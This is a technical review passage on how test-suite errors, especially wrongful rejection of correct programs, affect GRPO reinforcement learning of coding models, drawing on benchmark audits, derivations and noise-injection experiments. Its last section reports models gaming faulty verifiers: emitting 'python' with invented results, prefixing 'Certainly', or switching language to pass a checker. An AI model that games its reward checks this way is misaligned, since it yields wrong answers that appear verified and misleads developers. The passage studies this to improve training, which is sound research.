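Wang and colleagues automated their labeling with a system that assigns separate agents to different kinds of misalignment, then checks the agents' findings against the code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, it matched the human labels on 92% of SWE-Gym tasks. It typically cost $0.08 to $0.23 per task across the models they tried. Single prompts without tools matched 67% to 81% of the labels, depending on the model and prompt, and calling every task aligned would match 56%. The system is a cheap substitute for these annotators,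 but it uses their definition of misalignment, which overlooks interface names.

Human screening of benchmarks has also missed many tests that reject correct programs. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, even though three engineers had reviewed each task beforehand. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken, although that figure includes tests that are too lenient.

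### Why another audit counts fewer

*Arctic-SWE*, by Liu and colleagues, covers far more tasks and reports lower numbers. They took 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE and kept the 17,861 that passed an admission check. A single, smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged each task with access to the tests, the reference fix and a shell.

The judge answered three questions about each task in a fixed order: whether the reference fix resolves the issue, whether the tests check the change requested in the issue, and whether the issue states what the tests require. A task dropped out at the first bad answer. To answer the second question, the judge wrote two kinds of patches and scored them with the same program that computes rewards in training. The tests were too loose if a plausible but wrong patch received the reward, and too restrictive if a correct patch that differed from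 the reference fix received none.

One over-restrictive test is in walinuxagent-951, a task from a Microsoft Azure tool. The issue was that the help text omitted an option. The judge added the option to the text that `usage()` prints and confirmed that it appeared in the help output. The patch scored 0 because the test requires `usage()` to return the text instead of printing it.

| Verdict | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All three |
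|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 1,756 (50.0%) | 1,303 (24.5%) | 3,208 (35.5%) | 6,267 (35.1%) |
| Accepted with a rewritten issue | 330 (9.4%) | 473 (8.9%) | 430 (4.8%) | 1,233 (6.9%) |
| Tests over-restrictive | 282 (8.0%) | 1,227 (23.1%) | 1,634 (18.1%) | 3,143 (17.6%) |
| Tests off target | 28 (0.8%) | 642 (12.1%) | 215 (2.4%) | 885 (5.0%) |
| Tests too loose | 986 (28.1%) | 1,155 (21.8%) | 3,210 (35.5%) | 5,351 (30.0%) |
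| Reference fix inadequate | 96 (2.7%) | 499 (9.4%) | 331 (3.7%) | 926 (5.2%) |
| Judge error or failed rewrite | 37 (1.1%) | 9 (0.2%) | 10 (0.1%) | 56 (0.3%) |

The 55% for SWE-Gym is better compared with 24.5% of Liu and colleagues' tasks than with the 17.6% they call over-restrictive. The larger figure combines two categories that Zhang and colleagues count as one, since both kinds of task can fail a correct patch. When a test requires the reference fix's implementation, as in walinuxagent-951, Liu and colleagues call the task over-restrictive and reject it. When a test requires legitimate behaviour that the issue doesn't mention, they blame the issue and have the judge rewrite it.

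The table lists each task only under the first question it failed, so a task whose tests are too loose in one respect and too strict in another may not be counted as too strict. The judge noted an underspecified issue on 2,027 tasks, 792 of which had already failed an earlier question. Adding all 2,027 to the over-restrictive tasks, and counting tasks with both defects once, gives about 4,700 tasks, or 26%.

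Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the collections. Scale-SWE used a model to write each task statement from the tests, so the statement tends to mention what the tests check, and only 4.8% of its tasks needed a rewrite. SWE-rebench V2 has the largest share of over-restrictive tests, which rises to 32% when the rewritten issues are included.

The *Arctic-SWE* search was also less thorough. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models rate every assertion, and a single faulty one was enough to flag the task. The *Arctic-SWE* judge wrote patches for the test suite as a whole, so it missed a flaw unless it wrote a correct patch that the test rejected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts of these experiments are the judge's own and that nobody re-ran them independently. The two audits suggest that tests reject correct programs in somewhere between a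 quarter and a half of mined repository tasks, and that the share varies widely between collections.

### Flawed tasks and rejected programs

These percentages measure how many tasks are flawed, meaning that somebody found a correct patch that the tests reject. They don't measure ρ_FN, the share of a model's own correct patches that the tests reject, which depends on how the model tends to write them.

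The same share of flawed tasks can produce different values of ρ_FN. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are flawed and the model writes eight programs for each task. On each of the other 80 tasks, four programs are correct, and the tests accept all four. If two programs are correct on each flawed task and the tests reject one of them, then 20 of 360 correct programs go unrewarded, and ρ_FN is about 6%. If four are correct on each flawed task and the tests reject all four, then 80 of 400 go unrewarded, and ρ_FN is 20%.

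Even on flawed tasks, most failures have other causes. Zhang and colleagues re-ran the tests on patches that had earned no reward during training, this time with the flagged assertions switched off. On the 29 tasks where they could switch off all of these assertions, 268 of 864 patches (31%) then passed, while the other 69% still failed for other reasons.

The 31% isn't ρ_FN either, because it is a share of rejected patches, while ρ_FN is a share of correct ones. Some of the 268 patches may also be wrong, since passing the remaining tests is weak evidence of correctness. On tasks that remained after the audit, at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. Estimating ρ_FN for a training set would require reliably judging every patch in a sample of the model's output, including those that passed, and neither audit did this.

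## What one wrong rejection does to a policy update

In GRPO, a wrong rejection changes the advantage of every program in the group, because each advantage depends on the group's average reward and standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task, four of them correct, and the tests classify all eight correctly. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct program gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If the tests reject two of the correct programs, the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43.

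| Programs | Advantage, no errors | Advantage, two wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, accepted | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, rejected | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The update now gives the two rejected correct programs the same penalty as the wrong ones. This penalty is smaller than the one the wrong programs received before, and the two accepted programs get a larger push. The four correct programs still average +0.58, so the update favours correct code overall, but more weakly and based on two accepted programs instead of four. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that GRPO updates become noisier as the number of rewarded samples falls. When only one sample is rewarded, the update reinforces only that attempt.

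(Some implementations, including the one used for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which makes every advantage here about 6% smaller.)

The effect is larger when nearly all the programs are wrong or nearly all are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, it should get +2.65, but if the tests reject it, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If all eight are correct, the model has mastered the task and the group should produce no gradient. But if the tests reject one of them, that program gets −2.65, the lowest possible score in a group of eight with 0-or-1 rewards, and the other seven get +0.38.

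Such a group also carries full weight in training. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group with mixed rewards. By that measure, a group of eight correct programs, one of them wrongly rejected, counts as much as a group of four correct and four wrong programs.

### The chance of a gradient-carrying group

False negatives also change how often a group carries any gradient. Let q be the pass rate on a task, meaning the probability that one of the model's programs passes the tests. All G programs in a group pass with probability q^G, and all fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The remaining probability belongs to mixed groups:

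P(gradient) = 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

Let p be the true pass rate, the share of the model's programs that are correct. If the tests accept no wrong programs, the observed pass rate is q = (1 − ρ_FN) × p. When p is 10% and the tests make no errors, a group of eight programs has a 57% chance of producing a gradient. If ρ_FN is 50%, the observed pass rate falls to 5% and the chance of a gradient falls to 34%. The table gives this chance for other values of p and ρ_FN.

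| True pass rate | ρ_FN = 0 | ρ_FN = 10% | ρ_FN = 25% | ρ_FN = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 53% | 46% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 57% | 90% | 99% |

On hard tasks, false negatives remove gradient from groups that would have had some. On easy tasks, they can add gradient by giving different rewards to equally correct programs. With a true pass rate of 90% and a ρ_FN of 50%, 99% of groups carry gradient, but in about 43% of all groups every program is correct and the rewards differ only because of test errors. DAPO's filter keeps these groups because their rewards are mixed.

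The formula assumes that, for a given task, the eight rewards are independent and each has the same chance of being 1. Drawing the samples separately mostly ensures this. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) notes that answers to HumanEval+ coding problems typically diverge within the first 10 to 20 of about 400 tokens, and treats the remaining dependence as negligible. However, a crash that takes down every sandbox in a group violates the assumption.

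An over-specified test doesn't violate the independence assumption, since it judges each program separately. But it gives its task a false-negative rate ρ_FN that may be far from the training-set average. Suppose the average is 50% because the tests reject every correct program on half the tasks and none on the other half. Then only 28% of groups produce a gradient, whether the true pass rate is 10% or 90%. Using the average ρ_FN for every task would give 34% at the 10% pass rate and 99% at the 90% pass rate.

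The average pass rate can underpredict how many groups have equal rewards. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems. The average pass rate was about 26%. If each answer had passed independently with that probability, 9% of groups would have had equal rewards, but 65% did. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain this gap without any verifier errors, because a mix of very easy and very hard problems produces many groups with equal rewards. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) derives a general bound on this effect and reports a run in which 69% of 800 groups had equal rewards.

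Xin also found that verifier errors cluster within groups, with a correlation of 0.53. Under the usual correction for clustered samples, eight such verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Here, too, Xin could not separate dependence within a group from differences between problems, so the result doesn't refute the assumption, but it suggests that developers should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

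### How J scales the signal

When errors are random, a short derivation shows how much of the learning signal survives. Let c be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A correct program earns 1 − ρ_FN on average and a wrong one earns ρ_FP. One equation covers both:

E[reward | c] = ρ_FP + J × c

Setting c to 0 gives ρ_FP. Setting it to 1 gives ρ_FP + (1 − ρ_FN − ρ_FP), which is 1 − ρ_FN.

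Since a share p of the model's programs is correct, the average reward on the task is ρ_FP + J × p. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each program's reward, which leaves:

E[reward | c] − average reward = J × (c − p)

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and the result is c − p, so verifier errors multiply the mean-centred signal by J. The separate ρ_FP term cancels because it raises the expected reward of correct and wrong programs equally. Take the earlier example with ρ_FN = 0.25, ρ_FP = 0.10 and J = 0.65, and suppose that half the programs are correct. The expected signal for a correct program falls from +0.5 to +0.325, and the signal for a wrong one shrinks from −0.5 to −0.325. (In a small group, each program's own reward is part of the average. This shrinks the signal by a further factor of 7/8 when G is 8, with or without errors, so their ratio is still J.)

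Gupta and Joshi point out that the scaling by J is exact only for mean-centred advantages, such as those of Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. With 0-or-1 rewards, it is σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the observed pass rate. According to Rad and colleagues, the average advantage of correct programs is then J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. Without errors, the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The next table compares the two gaps when ρ_FN is 50% and there are no false positives, so J is 0.5.

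| True pass rate | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.29 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 58% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.01 | 30% |

If GRPO only subtracted the mean, half the gap would remain in every row. On hard tasks, false negatives make the rewards more uniform, so σ shrinks and dividing by it recovers part of the loss. On easy tasks, they make the rewards more varied, so σ grows and dividing by it shrinks the gap further. The division never makes up the whole loss. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that J/σ cannot exceed the gap there would be without errors.

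These gaps are approximate for groups as small as eight, because they use the long-run mean and standard deviation instead of each group's own. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns that normalizing the average rewards does not generally give the average of the normalized rewards. An exact calculation has to normalize every possible set of eight rewards before averaging.

Over a whole training run, the weaker signal slows learning and can lower final accuracy, though a developer who knows the error rates can partly correct for it.

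### Why partial credit may not help

If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, one unreasonable test lowers a correct program's reward only slightly. It can still lower the program's advantage a lot, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose all eight programs are correct, and one of the ten tests is over-specified. Four programs happen to pass it and earn 1.0, while the other four earn 0.9. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the second four had failed every test.

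*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommendation lists, analyses this amplification. With 0-or-1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling factor varies between mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards that average n people's votes, it can amplify a single vote n-fold. One training run with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another trained without trouble. The second run used a different model and a control on length. The paper therefore treats the n-fold figure as a worst case.

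In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model. That was not a coding task, but the same arithmetic applies here. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the eight correct programs get advantages of +0.05 or −0.05, a tenth of what they would get with 0-or-1 rewards.

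Partial credit can also help if the group contains a program that is clearly worse. Suppose four correct programs earn 1.0, three earn 0.9 because of the over-specified test, and a wrong one earns 0.2. Even after dividing by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.54, +0.15 and −2.60, so the three marked-down programs still get a small push upwards. With 0-or-1 rewards, those three would get −1, the same as the wrong program.

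Partial credit helps less on repository tasks, because most of their tests check old behaviour. If the only fail-to-pass test in the median SWE-bench task is over-specified, a correct patch that fails it over one detail still passes 51 of 52 tests. An empty patch also passes 51, so partial credit gives both the same reward.

### Wasted, weakened and misdirected updates

The effect of false negatives on a task depends on whether the tests reject all correct programs, some of them at random, or only those that lack a particular detail.

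If the tests reject every correct attempt in a group, the usual result is wasted compute. Zhang and colleagues trained their model three times on the 512 original SWE-Gym tasks. The 57 flawed tasks that the model had never solved made up 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those that carried a gradient. Each of those groups still required eight attempts, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Discarding groups with uniform rewards and drawing replacements doesn't recover that compute. When Sha and colleagues did so on maths problems, they generated 8,256 samples on average to obtain the 3,840 they used.

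Occasionally a sample on such a task does pass, and the resulting gradient can be misleading. In two of the training runs, the model attempted the Moto task 40 times, in five groups. Thirty attempts failed only the test for the function that the issue doesn't mention. The one attempt that passed was also the only one that changed that function. Four groups therefore produced no gradient, and the gradient from the fifth reinforced doing more than the issue required.

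Random rejections weaken the signal by the factors derived above and make it noisier, but on average it still points towards correct programs as long as J is positive. On a task the model always solves, p is 1 and c − p is 0, so the expected push is zero. The tests might reject a program in one group and a similar one in the next, so the effects roughly cancel over many groups.

Wrong rejections don't cancel out if the tests require a detail that the task doesn't specify. Zhang and colleagues examined a group of eight samples for the pandas task, where the hidden test requires the exact wording of the project's deprecation warning. All eight samples added a warning. Two reproduced the project's sentence and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks it. Zhang and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO loss, which gave the two passing samples an advantage of +0.75 and the other six −0.25,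 so the update favours the exact sentence over equally clear warnings.

The same thing can happen each time training returns to the task. Across six groups in two runs, eight samples earned the reward and 15 failed only the test that checks the warning. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on its wording, 11 of those 15 passed.

Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves supplied a substantial part of the training signal. They accounted for 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the gradient-carrying groups, or 12.2% of the groups if only verdicts upheld by both auditing models count. Zhang and colleagues could re-grade 20 of these tasks without the suspicious assertions. In those 20 tasks, 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one unrewarded patch that passed after re-grading.

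## How random rejections slow learning and lower accuracy

Random wrong rejections weaken a GRPO update, but on average the update still favours correct programs. Over the hundreds or thousands of updates in a training run, these errors may only slow learning, so that a longer run reaches the same accuracy, or they may lower the model's accuracy permanently. Researchers have reported both outcomes, in experiments that differ in length, subject and how they corrupt the rewards.

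### An equation for the whole run

Rad and colleagues follow a single quantity through training: the share p of correct programs among those the model writes for a task. In their simplest version the model chooses between two kinds of output, correct and wrong. GRPO shifts its preference according to how much higher the average advantage of correct programs is, which is the gap J/σ from the previous section. This gives

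dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where t counts training steps, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the task's rewards. One factor p(1 − p) reflects how often the samples include both kinds of program. The other comes from converting a change in preference into a change in probability, which is small when p is already close to 0 or 1. If the model never writes a correct program for a task, p stays at 0, because training has nothing to reinforce.

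Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is positive, p rises towards 1, however unreliable the tests are. When J is zero, p stays constant, and when J is negative, p falls towards 0. Under these assumptions, as long as J is positive, random errors change how long the model takes to learn but not the value that p approaches.

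As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues estimate that a run with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as an error-free run. The true factor varies over the run because the errors also change σ. The table gives this factor at three stages, calculated by solving the equation.

| Rise in the true pass rate | ρ_FN = 20% | ρ_FN = 50% | ρ_FP = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
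| 90% to 99% | 3.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 |

When each kind of error occurs alone, false negatives do little harm while the model is still bad at a task and a lot once it is nearly perfect, because they then cause most of the variation in the rewards. False positives do most of their damage at the start, when most programs are wrong. Rad and colleagues derive the same contrast for the end of training. The share of wrong programs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if there are any false negatives, and in proportion to 1/t² if there are none.

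A fuller version of the model allows several correct approaches to the same task. The one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Random errors slow this process but don't change which approach takes over, because they affect all correct approaches equally often.

### The assumptions behind it

The equation describes one task at a time, so J must be positive on each task, not just on average. If a test rejects every correct program for a task, ρ_FN is 1 and J cannot be above zero. The equation also assumes that every correct program is equally likely to be rejected, which is false when a test requires a specific function name.

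The argument holds even if the error rates change during training, as long as J stays positive. The rates probably do change. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* cites evidence from mathematics that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the model gets stronger, because stronger models write correct answers in more varied forms.

Other assumptions concern the training algorithm. The equation uses long-run averages, whereas sampling a real group of eight adds random variation to every update. It also assumes very small steps and leaves out any penalty for moving away from the original model. It treats tasks as independent, but in a real model they share parameters, so learning one task affects others. The equation does not include accuracy on new problems.

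### Flipped verdicts on Python problems

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the original tests' verdicts as correct and flipped each one independently at random, with fixed probabilities for correct and wrong programs. Each run used groups of eight and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on 594 held-out problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of them.

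| J | ρ_FN | ρ_FP | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. The near-total collapse at J = −0.1 is surprising for a value so close to 0. Rad and colleagues suspect an extra source of false negatives. A deteriorating model may write longer responses, and the software gives 0 to any response it cuts off.

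Accuracy rose throughout training in every setting with positive J, but the noisy runs were still behind after two passes. The experiment doesn't show whether these runs would have caught up with more training, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what accuracy the runs would eventually have reached.

The two runs at J = 0.3 are the most useful here because one has only false negatives and the other only false positives. The model gained more when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs than when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. The early part of training explains this better than the 1/t and 1/t² rates Rad and colleagues connect it with, because those rates favour the run without false negatives. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives.

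That calculation orders these two runs correctly but is too crude to predict the size of the gains. It also ranks the J = 0.7 run equal to the false-negative run, but the J = 0.7 run gained almost twice as much. One likely reason is that the 12.8% average combines problems the model usually solves with problems it almost never solves.

### Flipping groups or single samples

The same error rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which verdicts are wrong together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares four patterns of noise on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each. The models trained on 374 problems, with 16 samples per group and the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The 48 test results for a group form a grid with a row for each sample and a column for each test. The noise flips single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid,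 and passes and failures are equally likely to be flipped.

The table shows how many percentage points the best validation score dropped when the flip probability was 10%. The error-free scores were 0.900 for Qwen3 8B and 0.905 for GLM4 9B.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All results in the group | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One test, for every sample | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| All tests of one sample | 3.6 | 3.9 |
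| A single result | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability 10%, the update points in the right direction nine times out of ten, and the average update is 80% of the correct one. Errors in single samples have the same effect on the average reward, but they also change how samples rank within the group.

Groups in which every program is correct probably add to the difference. If the noise flips the whole grid or a whole column, all 16 rewards stay equal, so the group still produces no gradient. If it flips each sample separately with probability 10%, at least one reward changes in 81% of these groups, and those groups then produce a spurious gradient. Groups with only correct programs must be common by the end of training, when these models solve most of the problems.

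With Qwen3 8B, the researchers also raised the rate of whole-grid flips. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 at a 20% rate, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. The loss stayed below one point up to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval at that rate extends to a loss of 2.9 points because there were four runs and only 90 validation problems.

Part of this tolerance comes from a penalty that the noise did not affect. Responses without a code block received −0.25 regardless of the test results. Early in training, many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, so the models could improve their scores just by learning to finish.

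The rows for single samples are the relevant ones for test suites, because no common fault in a test suite swaps all the verdicts in a group. A test that wrongly rejects some of a group's correct programs changes the ranking within the group. A crash that gives every sample a 0 removes the differences between samples but doesn't reverse them.

### Lower accuracy in mathematics

The evidence for a lasting loss comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction that enough compute makes up for a poor verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, added false positives and false negatives to the rewards, and increased the number of samples per problem. The gap to training with error-free rewards persisted, and each increase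 in compute helped much less than the one before.

This result suggests that more compute may not make up for noisy rewards, but it tests the equation only indirectly. The equation predicts that the gap closes with more training steps, not with more samples per problem. Larger groups make each update less erratic but don't change its average direction or size much, because J/σ doesn't depend on the number of samples.

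El Mansouri and colleagues measured larger losses, also in mathematics. They flipped verdicts independently for each response and trained with Dr. GRPO. With ρ_FP = 0.1 and ρ_FN = 0.2, Qwen3-0.6B scored 69.4% on GSM8K instead of 74.3%, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.8% instead of 65.7%. With ρ_FP = 0.4 and ρ_FN = 0.5, they scored only 48.4% and 35.0%. At these rates J is still positive, but at 0.1 it is so small that a model is unlikely to learn much in a run of ordinary length.

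On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results varied wildly between models. At J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. (Their one experiment on code replaced the tests with a learned reward model, so it says little about test suites.)

### Why the results disagree

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these findings are compatible given their different training set-ups. The simplest difference is the length of the run, because any slowdown in learning looks like a loss of accuracy if training stops early enough. In the MBPP experiment, a model trained on each problem about 33 times in 260 steps, and the noise was new each time, so many errors cancelled out. Rad and colleagues' model trained on each problem twice.

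A second difference is the KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, which many developers use to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull back to the original model. Verifier errors weaken only the pull of the rewards, so training settles closer to the original model, and extra training doesn't change this. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower than it would be without errors, and Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation.

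The proof guarantees a difference, but its size depends on β. For a task that the original model solves 10% of the time, with ρ_FN = 50% and no false positives, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final pass rate of 45% without errors and 31% with them if β is 1. If β is 0.1, both rates are above 99.9%. The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, which no real run does. In Rad and colleagues' version, the penalty is relatively stronger near the extremes, so the gap closes more slowly as β shrinks. Both experiments on code set β to zero, so a KL penalty cannot explain their loss of accuracy.

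El Mansouri and colleagues' main runs also lacked ratio clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of samples can push the model. With clipping on MBPP, for example, the training objective stopped rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it had risen by 28%. Rad and colleagues' equation leaves out clipping because it has no effect when steps are very small. Real steps are larger, so clipping may limit the damage from a misleading group of samples. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short experiment raised the noisy result by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that clipping steadies training but does not remove the bias in the rewards.

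None of this explains the gap between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which faced the same noise in the same study. Gupta and Joshi describe another mathematics experiment in which the ranking reversed. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Neither model family is consistently more robust, and J alone does not predict which model will fail.

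### False negatives on their own

Most of these experiments flip verdicts in both directions, so their losses cannot be attributed to wrong rejections alone. The clearest result for code comes from a run where Rad and colleagues rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones. The model gained 40% as much as it did with error-free verdicts over the same number of steps. The audits suggest a far lower rate of wrong rejections for a whole training set, though the rate for individual tasks can easily exceed 70%.

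*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes a separate sweep of 25 combinations of ρ_FN and ρ_FP, but it cannot show which kind of error is worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. If exactly one of these happened, all rewards in the group were equal, so the group provided no learning signal. If both happened, the advantages were reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged.

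The sweep does give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Each combination had essentially one run, and pairs that should have performed alike differed by up to 2.6 points. The losses from sample-level noise are not much larger, at 3.0 to 4.6 points, and each rests on only one or two noisy runs. The sweep also suggests that losing groups at random does little harm when training repeats problems often. With ρ_FN at 50% and ρ_FP at 5%, half the groups lost their test signal, yet the best score was 0.896, compared with 0.900 without errors.

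On math problems, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives, the opposite of the result on Python problems. The equation may explain the difference. At equal J, false positives slow learning more when the pass rate is below 50%, and false negatives slow it more when the pass rate is above 50%. The Python model never solved more than 21% of held-out problems. GSM8K is easier, and El Mansouri and colleagues' similarly small models solved 66% to 74% of its problems after error-free training. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the difficulty while holding J fixed. If it is right, wrong rejections do more harm as a model improves on its training tasks.

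Two further results, both from outside code, concern false negatives alone. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, random false negatives mostly delayed learning, but Gupta and Joshi note that an OLMo model finished lower when ρ_FN was 50%. *TinyV* (2025) studied false negatives that occurred without being injected. It trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems and used a language model to find correct answers that the rule-based verifier had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that with these errors in place, models learned more slowly at the start and reached an average score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the errors were repaired. However, these rejections were systematic rather than random, because they depended on how the model wrote its answer.

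## How repeated rejections teach a model the quirks of its tests

A model can't learn to avoid random rejections, because nothing in its answers causes them. But if the verifier rejects correct answers for a recurring reason, the model can earn more reward by changing how it writes them. Egashira and colleagues tested what models learn from such errors, using sums of decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could start with an error-free verifier, add one kind of error, and still measure how often the model's answers were actually correct.

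They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new sums, and the model answered each sum four times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 21% of such sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16%.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

Some of the added errors depended on `\[`, the two characters that open a displayed formula in the typesetting language LaTeX. Models trained without errors often wrote these characters. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer that contained them, and in another it rejected every correct answer that lacked them. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training, judged without errors. The last three rows show false positives for comparison.

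| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

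The rejections based on format mostly delayed learning. According to Egashira and colleagues, the model first drops the habit that triggers the rejections, and only then gets useful rewards for its arithmetic. Three of the four runs still finished within half a point of error-free training. The fourth run, OLMo with a verifier that required `\[`, finished about nine points lower. Egashira and colleagues say that systematic false negatives generally delay learning, but the table doesn't show whether a longer run would have closed that gap.

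The most extreme verifier rewarded only correct answers that langdetect, a software library, classified as a language other than English. ρ_FN therefore began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused langdetect to misclassify its answers. Accuracy then rose, after a longer delay than in the format experiments. A developer who watched only accuracy would have seen a slow start and missed both changes in the models' answers.

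A made-up example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct and, independently, 5% are not in English. If the verifier accepts only correct answers that are not in English, 1% of answers earn a reward. In groups of four, about 4% of groups then carry a gradient, compared with 59% under an error-free verifier. With 64 groups per step, two or three carry a gradient instead of 38. But each of them makes correct non-English answers more likely, so later steps contain more of these answers. As the non-English share of correct answers rises from 5% to 95%, ρ_FN falls from 95% to 5%.

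A model can learn the quirks of its tests only if it sometimes writes a correct answer in an accepted form. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, because the model receives no useful signal.

Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier accepted any output that contained "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and almost all their answers were wrong. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they mostly put it in front of sound arithmetic. Accuracy improved but stayed well below the level reached with error-free training, because an output could earn the reward without being correct. With false negatives alone, a model still has to get the sum right to earn the reward.

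Real verifiers make both kinds of error, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. In one experiment, the verifier accepted "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, which also stopped it from writing "Certainly", so its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same rules.

### From one rule to hundreds of different tests

In the arithmetic experiments, one rule applied to every sum, so a single change in the model's output removed all the rejections. Over-specified repository tests have little in common with one another, so learning the warning text for a pandas test doesn't help a model pass a test in Moto. Each task also comes up rarely. In their training runs, Zhang and colleagues used 80 steps of 16 tasks each, which covered the 512 original SWE-Gym tasks only two and a half times.

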